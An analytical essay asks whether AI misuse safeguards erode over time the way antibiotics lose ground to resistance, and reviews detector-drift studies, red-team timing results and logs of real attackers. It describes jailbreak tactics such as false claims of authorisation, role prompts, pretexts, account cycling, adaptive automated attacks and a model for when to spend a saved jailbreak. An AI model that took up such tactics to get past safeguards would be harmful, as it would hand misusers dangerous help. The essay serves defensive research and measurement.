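# Do Misuse Safeguards on AI Models Erode the Way Antibiotics Do?

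## How antibiotic resistance spreads, and what misuse safeguards do

AI companies build misuse safeguards to stop users from getting harmful help from an AI model, such as instructions for a chemical weapon or working malware, and attackers look for ways around them. Antibiotics, which kill bacteria or stop them from growing, have a similar problem, because resistant bacteria spread more as people use the drugs more. *Genes and physiological strategies in bacterial antibiotic resistance*, a review of the field, reports resistance to every antimicrobial drug now in clinical use. The question is whether misuse safeguards lose their effect in the same way and, if so, whether the remedies doctors have tried would also work for AI companies.

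This matters because a company judges a model safe at one point and then leaves it in public use for months. If safeguards wear out, a model that was safe at release may become unsafe even though nobody has changed it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a developer would have to make. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. This one includes the claim that the safeguards will stay effective for as long as the model is available. Because that can change as more adversaries turn up, the hypothetical developer keeps attacking its own model after launch and forecasts the risk one month ahead, so the approval in effect expires after a month unless new tests renew it.

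### The safeguards, and what a jailbreak is

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to turn down dangerous requests. Developers usually add some adversarial training, in which they collect attacks and teach the model to refuse those too.

Training doesn't prevent every harmful answer, so many developers add safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests (input classifiers) or answers (output classifiers) and block those they judge harmful. A classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful requests or answers it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it blocks. Making a given classifier stricter lowers its false negative rate but raises its false positive rate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block a band of requests that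 are probably harmless, and calls this band a safety margin.

Developers also monitor how people use the model, looking for suspicious patterns, including ones that no single request would reveal. Monitoring can lead to bans. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that suspends accounts after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and reports the worst cases to the police. It also checks identities so that a banned user can't simply open another account.

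A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Jailbreaks range from nearly harmless to very serious. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

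Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, write that such jailbreaks "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards". They reason from the case of a novice attempting a long technical process, who needs help at many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works once or gives vague answers wouldn't help the novice much, but one that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly every question would.

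### How bacteria become resistant

Bacteria make copying errors, or mutations, when they divide. Most mutations do nothing useful, but a few make the cell harder for a drug to kill, for instance by changing the shape of the molecule the drug attacks or by helping the cell pump the drug out. The cell's descendants inherit the change. When the drug arrives, it kills or slows the sensitive cells while the resistant ones keep dividing, so the resistant share of the population grows, a process biologists call selection.

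Antibiotics can favour resistant bacteria even at doses too low to stop sensitive ones from growing. In *Selection of Resistant Bacteria at Very Low Antibiotic Concentrations*, Gullberg, Cao and colleagues (2011) grew resistant and sensitive strains together and counted each by its fluorescent tag. The resistant strain outcompeted the sensitive one above a threshold that, depending on the drug and the mutation, was between a quarter and 1/230 of the concentration that stops sensitive bacteria from growing. The team also started 20 cultures from sensitive *Salmonella* and kept them at a quarter of the inhibitory dose of streptomycin. After 400 generations, all 20 contained cells that could withstand more than eight times the dose that had stopped the original strain.

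Bacteria can also pass genes sideways to cells that are not their descendants. Often the genes travel on plasmids, small rings of DNA that move from cell to cell and sometimes from species to species. One plasmid can carry several resistance genes, so a cell may pick up resistance to several drugs in one step. (Cross-resistance is something else: there, a single change defeats several drugs.)

Genomic evidence suggests that in the common species reviewed in *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* (Blanquart, 2019), resistance spreads mainly because a few successful strains multiply. Successful gene transfers are rare, even over years or decades. A strain typically acquires resistance genes once, then copies them to its descendants as it multiplies. For example, one *E. coli* lineage that emerged in the late 1980s with resistance to two classes of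 drug has kept the same set of resistance genes ever since.

Resistance also tends to make bacteria less fit when the drug is absent, a loss called the fitness cost. The molecule that the drug attacks usually serves a function in the bacterium, and an altered version may work less well. Melnyk, Wong and Kassen (2014), in *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations*, pooled data on 179 mutations and found that resistant bacteria had on average 0.88 of the fitness of their sensitive parents, though some mutations reduced fitness little or not at all. A later compilation of 220 measurements, in *Ecology-based approach to predict no-effect antibiotic concentrations for minimizing environmental selection*, found lower fitness costs for resistance carried on plasmids, which bacteria can pass to one another, than for resistance in the chromosome.

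### The arithmetic of selection

The basic model needs one equation. Let R be the odds of resistant to sensitive bacteria, meaning the number of resistant cells for each sensitive one. After t generations,

R(t) = R(0) × e^(st)

where s, the selection coefficient, is the advantage of the resistant type per generation. If s is positive the resistant cells gain ground, and if it is negative they lose it. Gullberg and colleagues used the same relation in reverse to measure s from their cell counts, as ln(R(t)/R(0)) divided by t.

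Suppose, for illustration, that one bacterium in a million is resistant and the drug gives it an advantage of s = 0.1 per generation. For resistant bacteria to make up half the population, the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria has to grow a millionfold. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so this takes about 13.8 / 0.1 = 138 generations. The laboratory cultures of Gullberg's team went through ten generations a day, and at that rate 138 generations would take about two weeks.

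Now suppose the doctors withdraw the drug. Resistance then lowers a bacterium's fitness by 0.01 per generation, so s = −0.01. For the resistant share to fall from one half to 1%, the odds must fall from 1 to 1/99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about 4.6 / 0.01 = 460 generations. Losing most of the resistance takes more than three times as long as acquiring it did.

Neither value of s is far-fetched. At a thirtieth of the inhibitory dose of tetracycline, Gullberg's sensitive *Salmonella* grew about 15% slower, which works out at an s of roughly 0.12 if resistance costs nothing. As for the cost, *Effects of low concentrations of erythromycin, penicillin, and virginiamycin on bacterial resistance* cites measurements between 0.2% and 3% for mutants that low doses had selected. The slow decline does depend heavily on that number, though. At the average cost that Melnyk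 and colleagues found, the fall to 1% would take only a few dozen generations. (Real resistance has often outlasted the withdrawal of a drug.)

The model also implies that resistance is very hard to detect in its early stages. In the example, the resistant type takes 92 of the 138 generations to reach even 1% of the population. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* makes the same general point, that an advantageous variant spends most of its rise at low frequency. A laboratory testing a hundred samples would probably find no resistance for most of those 92 generations. Resistance would then appear to rise suddenly, even though s stayed the same throughout.

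Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, explains that the odds grow exponentially only if s stays constant, so the advantage must not depend on how crowded the population is or how common each type has become. The equation also assumes that resistant cells are already present. If there are none, a surviving mutant must first arise, which in small populations can take longer than the spread itself. Simple models also predict that the fitter strain takes over completely, but Blanquart points out that most kinds of resistance have settled at an intermediate level or are moving toward one.

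### From bacteria to attackers

The comparison with AI already has an advocate. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, an economics paper, applies it to AI agents that have gone wrong, rather than to human misusers. Know-how for evading safeguards can pass between agents in text and files, much as plasmids pass between bacteria. Weak safeguards are dangerous for the same reason that low doses are, because an agent that meets them repeatedly can learn to get round them. For human attackers, the correspondence would look like this:

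| Bacteria and drugs | Attackers and safeguards | Where the match may fail |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | A misuse safeguard | Developers can repair a safeguard, but doctors can't repair a drug |
| A mutation | A new attack idea | Mutations arise by chance, but attackers plan |
| Inheritance and gene transfer | Reusing and sharing prompts | An attacker can keep a jailbreak secret |
| Fitness cost | The effort a jailbreak takes and the answer quality it loses | An attacker pays only when using the jailbreak |

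The row on inheritance and sharing has some direct support. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one. The new model therefore still had a weakness that attackers already knew how to exploit.

The match in the fitness cost row looks weaker. A resistant bacterium carries the burden of resistance all the time, which is why sensitive rivals can outgrow it once the drug has gone. Keeping a prompt in a file takes no effort, so the slow decline over 460 generations in the worked example may have no counterpart in AI. Jailbreaks can still be hard to use. If a jailbroken model produces many answers and only some are any good, the attacker needs the expertise to sort them, and Anthropic's scale rates such a jailbreak as less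 severe for that reason.

Attackers who can plan should be harder to defend against, because they can study a defence, guess how it works and aim at the weak spot without waiting for a lucky accident. Chassang names this kind of forward-looking reasoning as a limit of the bacterial analogy and turns to insurgencies for that side of the problem.

Developers can repair safeguards, which helps the defender. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, including those posted online. That would break the assumption of a constant s, because the developer is likely to see and patch a jailbreak that spreads widely, which would shorten the time it works. There is no comparably quick way to counter a common resistance gene.

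It is less clear how much repairing safeguards helps. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes an arms race in which defenders mostly react, while new jailbreaks are easy enough to make that even bloggers maintain working ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the lag to developers needing specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, even late repair is unreliable. The developer can't recall the copies or make anyone install an update, so the safeguard, like an antibiotic, stays largely unchanged after release.

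### Three senses of erosion

Erosion is a loss of protection over time, and that can mean three things which need not occur together.

An unchanged safeguard may catch less over time as attacks change. This decline would be the closest parallel to antibiotic resistance, in which the drug stays the same while the bacteria change. Measuring it requires testing an unchanged safeguard against newer attacks.

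The best safeguards available may also become easier to break. Because these safeguards change from year to year, the relevant measure is how much time or money an attacker needs to beat the strongest of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) reported that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. It would take repeated rounds of this test to show a trend. Older figures suggest that safeguards were not eroding. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that the success rate of prompt injection, a related kind of attack through crafted inputs, had been falling slightly in developers' own reports, though attackers who had ten tries still got through about half the time.

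Finally, keeping the same level of protection may take more staff, more computing power or more blocking of harmless requests. In medicine, Melnyk and colleagues cite an estimate that resistance costs Europe at least 1.5 billion euros a year. For AI, the same *International AI Safety Report 2025* update mentions "some evidence" that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. This is consistent with newer models being harder to attack, if developers are spending much more to protect them.

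A company could easily find that last year's detector now fails, this year's works better than any before it, and its costs have doubled. Whether its safeguards have eroded depends on whether erosion is judged by the old detector's performance, the new detector's performance, or cost.

Discovering a bypass doesn't by itself show that a safeguard has eroded, because the safeguard may never have stopped that attack. FAR.AI's testers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, depending on the domain. That is very weak protection, but it's a single measurement, and showing erosion takes at least two, some time apart.

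## A jailbreak detector left unchanged for nine months

Showing that a safeguard erodes requires testing it repeatedly. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, did this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. They trained a jailbreak detector, a safety classifier that flags requests containing a jailbreak, on one month of data from early 2023, then left it unchanged and measured how many jailbreaks it missed over the next nine months. Such tests seem to be rare. In October 2026, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still cited this one as its evidence that detectors get worse as attacks change.

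### Where the jailbreaks came from

AI companies keep their users' requests private, so the team built a dataset from public sources instead. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted them up or down. The team used 188 Internet Archive copies of the site to track each jailbreak's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) through the year, as an estimate of its popularity on a given day. The team then drew ten jailbreaks for every day to simulate two kinds of attacker. Novices were more likely to pick jailbreaks with many votes, while experienced attackers favoured those whose votes were rising fast. Each jailbreak became available on the day it received the most votes, which the team treated as the day it went viral.

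Another 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The researchers had to relabel much of the collection by hand, because many of the prompts marked as jailbreaks weren't universal. The harmless queries come from WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations. The researchers also found 54 jailbreaks hidden in that log.

The jailbreaks are real, but the daily traffic is simulated. Votes reflect what visitors to one website liked, which may differ from what attackers used. The 3,000 JailbreakChat samples also have limited variety, because they consist of at most 76 jailbreaks repeated with different harmful requests.

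### The drift

The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end of the nine months. Both figures are for a false positive rate of 0.1%, which means the detector blocks one harmless request in a thousand. The rate has to be that low because harmless requests far outnumber jailbreaks. Even at that rate, a service with ten million harmless requests a day would block 10,000 of them.

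This is erosion in the first sense, an unchanged safeguard catching less, although the detector still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at the end. An average month in the dataset has only about 390 jailbreaks, so misses rose from roughly one a month to roughly twenty, and one popular jailbreak that the detector failed to recognise could account for most of those twenty. The miss rate also depends partly on chance in training. Across ten training runs, the detector missed an average of 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period, give or take two percentage points. The decline would have looked much smaller at a less strict setting, because with a false positive rate of 1% the detector missed only 2.5% of the last month's jailbreaks.

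### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The obvious remedy is to have people label new requests every week and retrain the detector on them, but this is expensive. Piet's team tried a cheaper method, in which people label only the first month's requests.

The team trains a first detector on that month's data. During the following week, the detector labels every new request as a jailbreak or harmless. The team adds those requests to the training data, treats the detector's labels as correct, and trains a new detector on everything collected so far. The new detector labels the next week's requests, and so on.

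This weekly routine cut the miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining on human labels also gave 0.3%.

The detector could learn from its own labels because new jailbreaks in this dataset mostly resembled older ones. It was less confident about a new variant but still labelled it correctly, and training on that variant helped it recognise the next, slightly more distant one. If a jailbreak looks too different from earlier ones, the detector labels it harmless, and retraining reinforces the mistake.

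When the detector started with only one week of human labels, retraining it on its own labels stopped helping as the retraining became less frequent. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining, and 4.5% with retraining every two months, the same as with no retraining. Retraining on human labels kept the miss rate at 0.4% or lower at all three intervals. For one cheaper version of the detector, retraining on its own labels raised the miss rate from 3.6% to 4.4% at a false positive rate of 1%.

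A sudden change in attacks is even harder to detect. The team tested the retrained detector on jailbreaks generated by two computer programs, a kind of attack absent from the dataset. Of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% from one program and 14% from the other.

### Recognising jailbreaks by their effects

For such cases the team built a second method, active monitoring, which tests what a jailbreak does, regardless of what it looks like. First, a moderation tool checks the model's answer, and the process continues only if the answer is harmful. A language model then separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. Finally, the system tries the jailbreak on ten other harmful requests, each asking for a different type of harm. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system counts the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

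At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers. (The paper's introduction misprints this as the share it caught.) It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, including failed ones, which it isn't meant to find. The retrained detector missed only 0.2% on the same data. On the computer-generated attacks, active monitoring did better than the retrained detector, catching 51% and 79% of the effective ones.

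Active monitoring also didn't get worse over the ten months. That makes sense, because attackers can reword a jailbreak endlessly, but it still has to produce harmful answers to be useful to them. But the method can't start until the model has given a harmful answer, so it is better suited to finding new jailbreaks than to stopping their first use. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could add the jailbreaks it finds to the detector's training data.

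### Was the drift resistance?

The spread of jailbreaks in 2023 did look somewhat like the spread of bacteria. In *Do Anything Now*, the study that produced JailbreakHub, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) sorted 1,405 jailbreak prompts into 131 families by similarity of wording. The 91% of families with fewer than nine prompts were each shared by an average of two accounts over 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. People copied prompts that worked, altered them and passed them on, which is a form of inheritance with variation. Some variants clearly did better than others, and most of the rest soon disappeared.

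The Berkeley detector didn't affect which jailbreaks did better, because nobody had deployed it in 2023. The study also explicitly assumes that attackers don't know about it or don't try to get around it. The medical equivalent would be a drug that is never given to patients, only tested in a laboratory on new samples of bacteria that have never been exposed to it. If the drug worked less well on later samples, something other than the drug must have changed the bacteria.

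The most likely cause is OpenAI's own updates to its models. Shen and colleagues ran prompts from the largest families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. People who relied on those prompts then had good reason to look for others. They could have started by altering the old ones, since altering the most effective prompt raised its success rate on the November model from 48% to as much as 86%, usually within a few tries.

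The detector's decline is therefore at most a kind of cross-resistance, in which changes that helped prompts get past the model's training also made them harder for the detector to recognise. Nobody has shown even that, since the kinds of prompts people post on a website could change for other reasons. The 5.5% figure doesn't measure how fast a detector fails when attackers are trying to beat it. Attackers who adapted to this detector could have made it fail much sooner.

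### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

The data are also old. In 2023, jailbreaking was largely a public hobby, and the models were far less useful to criminals than today's.

A newer case comes from live traffic at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that put a safety classifier into service on 30 March 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier had needed updates for 15 new threats by June. On six of them, the original version scored between 22 and 84 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and the updated version scored 96 or higher. These results don't show faster erosion than at Berkeley, because the researchers chose threats that had slipped past the classifier. Three of the six were subjects it had never learned to block, such as help with gambling, so those gaps were probably there on the first day.

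Sangfor's updates took 16 to 24 hours each, including about two hours of staff time. Staff confirm every new threat before the system trains on it, partly so that attackers can't poison the training data. A detector that trains on all its own labels without review lacks this protection.

The Sangfor study shows what got past one classifier, but not how individual attackers worked. In August 2026 Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers' own machines. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, as Axios reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Across models and platforms, the attacker simply claimed to have permission most of the time, and the model complied.

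The safeguards sometimes worked. Models asked several users for proof of authorisation, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website. But refusals often came too late or changed little. One model wrote the basic version of a man's tool for flooding websites with traffic before it began to resist. Another attacker argued at length with a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored one and got the work done there.

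Talos doesn't report how often requests succeeded, and its sample consists of people who carelessly left their logs exposed. Claims of permission are also unusually believable in cybersecurity, because professionals make the same requests for legitimate reasons. A similar claim might be much less effective for someone asking about nerve agents.

But more capable attackers also seem to use simple methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers linked to China and North Korea who began by telling the model it was a security expert, which Google calls a simple form of attack.

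Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, go further and dispute that attackers and defenders are in an escalating arms race, though they call the present balance fragile. In a dataset of 2.2 million conversations, they found that jailbreaks were barely more complex than ordinary chats and that their complexity stayed flat over time. This evidence is limited because they count a conversation as a jailbreak only if an automatic tool rates the user's words as toxic, so a polite false claim of permission would usually pass as normal. The trend over time also comes from WildChat alone, and Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts grew longer from month to month.

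### How strong selection is

If plain claims usually work, selection for better jailbreaks must be weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plain claim works 80% of the time and an elaborate jailbreak 90%, and that attackers repeat each method in proportion to its success. The elaborate method then gains on the plain one by a factor of 0.9/0.8 per round, so s in the selection equation is about 0.12. Starting from one attack in a million, the elaborate method would need nearly 120 rounds to become as common as the plain claim. If the developer cuts the plain claim's success to 5%, s rises to about 2.9 and the same change takes five rounds. The extra effort an elaborate jailbreak requires would slow its spread in both cases and might stop it in the first.

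A safeguard that rarely stops anyone may therefore look stable for years because attackers have no reason to change. Attackers do show signs of adapting to safeguards that stop them. Google describes an attacker who, after its Gemini model refused a request, posed as a contestant in a hacking competition, got help, and kept using that story for several weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that other attackers respond to usage limits by automatically cycling through accounts. The attacker who moved to an uncensored model adapted without defeating any safeguard, which weakens selection for attacks that defeat the remaining safeguards.

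There is a less comforting explanation for the simple attacks in the logs. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that skilled attackers may be saving their best methods for more capable models. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and patch, but waiting also carries a risk, because someone else may find it first. The essay puts the expected value of waiting Δ months at

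U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

where h is the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which its chance of still working halves, and τ is the time in which AI capabilities double. The best wait is h/ln 2 − τ months, or zero if that is negative. With the essay's τ of 4.3 months, a jailbreak with a half-life of a year is worth saving for about 13 months, while one with a half-life under three months is best used at once.

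Nobody knows how many attackers think this way, and they probably wouldn't show up in the Talos logs. But if the model is roughly right, patching quickly both shortens the time a jailbreak works and gives attackers a reason to use their best jailbreaks early, while AI models are less capable and developers have a chance to see the attacks.

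## How long experts need to break leading models, 2024 to 2026

The Berkeley study followed a single unchanged detector. Erosion in the second sense means that the best safeguards are getting easier to break, and testers can check for it by timing how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak in each new system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the companies that make them, has published several of these measurements.

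### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. For each model, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. This took ten minutes for the first model, which still had a publicly known weakness, and the model then complied with 98% of the requests. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which succeeded on 89%. The safeguards therefore became harder to break rather than eroding, with the second model requiring about 40 times the effort. The institute links the improvement to extra layers of protection, including new training methods, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

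Progress was uneven, though. Experts took 30 minutes to break one recent model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than ten times as long to break those of a recent model from another company. Within a single model, a universal jailbreak took five hours for biology and ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. An open-weight model took 20 minutes. Some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Results varied partly because developers build some monitoring systems for only one kind of misuse, and because subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block.

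With gaps this large, the apparent trend can depend on which models are compared. Someone who compared a well-defended model from early 2025 with a poorly defended one from later that year would conclude that safeguards were collapsing.

The institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their defences. In that case, the rise from ten minutes to seven hours could reverse if a developer stopped making that effort.

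The 40-fold figure also comes from comparing only two of the more than 30 systems the institute has studied, on one of the most heavily defended subjects. The attackers were experts, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. Each model had its own safeguards, so the comparison can't show whether the first model's safeguards would be easier to break today.

The testing also affects later results. OpenAI says it received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the institute and used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and strengthen its monitoring. The institute's next test of an OpenAI model may then take longer partly because the company has already blocked the methods the testers know best. Attackers with other methods might not face the same delay. But the testers also gain experience, which should shorten their times.

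### Six hours for GPT-5.5

In spring 2026 the institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious request in the test, including tasks the model carries out over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version held up, so the six-hour figure applies only to the safeguards before those updates.

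The drop from seven hours to six isn't evidence of erosion, because the seven-hour figure was for biology and the six-hour figure was for cybersecurity. The institute had earlier broken one model in ten minutes outside biology, so if anything, six hours for cybersecurity suggests that protection had spread beyond the subject that developers defended first.

Chance also matters when each figure comes from a single search. If an expert were equally likely to succeed in any given minute, one seven-hour search would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average of anywhere between about 2 and 280 hours. A difference between six hours and seven could easily be chance, and even the gap between ten minutes and seven hours would only just be statistically significant. The evidence for that gap is somewhat stronger than this calculation suggests, because the model broken in ten minutes had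 a weakness that was already public and the other apparently didn't.

### GPT-6 Astra

Later safeguards look stronger, although this evidence comes from the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes jailbreak testing by four outside security firms. OpenAI told the firms which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which ordinary attackers don't learn. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked forbidden help, and OpenAI also checked how much of its ability the model retained. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

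OpenAI itself did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and it added protections against them. Finding nothing would mean much more after a month of searching than after a day, but OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the four firms spent, so their result can't extend the institute's series.

The system card also contains figures that could easily be mistaken for erosion. OpenAI tested three generations of models on a fixed set of jailbreaks, without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the finished product. These are the shares of attacks that each model refused:

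| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI's attack programs had written these prompts to beat earlier models, so the older models were bound to do badly. Penicillin would likewise score terribly against a new drug if a laboratory tested both on bacteria that had survived penicillin, even if it still cured most patients.

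Astra's scores are more informative because half the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI hadn't used to train the model. Astra had therefore learned to do more than recognise its training examples. OpenAI reports that Astra also beat its predecessors against attackers that adapt to the model's answers, which is a harder test.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the stronger protection came with more refusals of harmless requests. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. This isn't clearly erosion in the third sense, because protection increased too. The testing also took a lot of computing. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming used the equivalent of running a single A100, a data-centre chip, for about 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years,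 counting only the computing for the model under attack.

### Old attacks fail, adaptive ones still work

Automated attacks can make far more attempts than human experts can. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an AI model to attack two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The study first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. In the revision, an attack counts as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rate the answer as harmful.

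Some attacks put each request into one of six standard disguises and did not adapt to the model's response. These succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. In the strongest adaptive attack, the attacking model revised its request based on the target's answers. This succeeded on 8.52% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.02% of those to Fable 5.

The percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the adaptive attack could try several versions of a request and still count as one attempt. It is fairer to compare how many of the 7,826 requests each approach succeeded on. The six fixed disguises together succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so they worked on at most 80 requests, or about 1%. The adaptive attack worked on more than eight times as many.

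A jailbreak can stop working once developers train new models to refuse it, whereas a resistance gene that protected bacteria from a drug in the 1980s generally still protects them from that drug. FAR.AI's result for DeepSeek shows that old jailbreaks don't always stop working. Training against known jailbreaks also doesn't help much against an attacker who can adapt, since most of the adaptive attacks that succeeded did so within the first one or two revisions.

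Newer models weren't always safer either. Franco used two of the attack methods on all three models, and together they succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest. Among the 2026 results, this is the closest to erosion in the second sense. However, a different AI model carried out the attacks on Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker would make any target look weaker. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but not its exact size. On requests that would endanger children, Fable 5.1 resisted the strongest adaptive attack better than Fable 5 did, so the decline wasn't general.

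Fable 5's low rate is partly due to how often it gave no answer. It answered 56.1% of the attempts in that comparison, while Opus 4.8 answered 91.0%. Among the requests each model answered, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

### Why success rates from different tests don't compare

In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco's researchers had got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and obtained information about biological weapons. The headline gave a much higher figure, with success rates of up to 88%.

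That number matches the highest rate in a broader Cisco study from May, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and adaptive conversations succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time. If the headline's 88% comes from that study, it is the rate for the most vulnerable of the 15 models, not for all three chatbots in the story.

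The success rates in these studies measure different things, so they can't be combined into a trend. Cisco's adaptive attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, and Franco's strongest one succeeded 8.52% of the time on the later Opus 4.8. The second rate is about a quarter lower, but that does not establish an improvement.

One difference is who judges the answers. Franco's June version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three AI judges and reported a success rate of about 11% for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8. The revision replaced the panel, and the rate for that attack on the same model fell to 8.52%. Across the two methods used on all three models, Opus 4.8's rate is more than seven times as high if one judge's vote is enough (10.39%) as it is if all five must agree (1.37%).

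The number of tries matters at least as much. If each try has a probability p of succeeding, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt to break a model has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. One study could therefore report 2% and another 64% for the same model. Real attempts aren't independent, because an adaptive attacker learns from failures and a model may refuse some requests however often someone asks.

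The tests also use different requests. Cisco's single prompts include attempts to get profanity and hate speech, which developers may guard less carefully than biological weapons. A model can also behave very differently on its own than in a product. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks in OpenAI's test of the bare model, yet its safeguards held in FAR.AI's July test. Conley and Chang tested models without product filters, and even then, turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by almost 45 percentage points.

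Success rates are safer to compare within one study than across studies. In Cisco's tests, 2.74% of single prompts and 24.68% of adaptive attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which fits Franco's finding that adaptation helps attackers. But all three Amazon models that Cisco tested did worse against the single prompts. Measuring erosion with success rates would require repeating one test over time with the same requests, judges and number of tries. The attackers would still have to improve, or the test would only show how well models resist old attacks.

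### Does a mathematical proof settle the question?

By December 2025 the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that there is a mathematical reason to expect this. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. NIST presented the work in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

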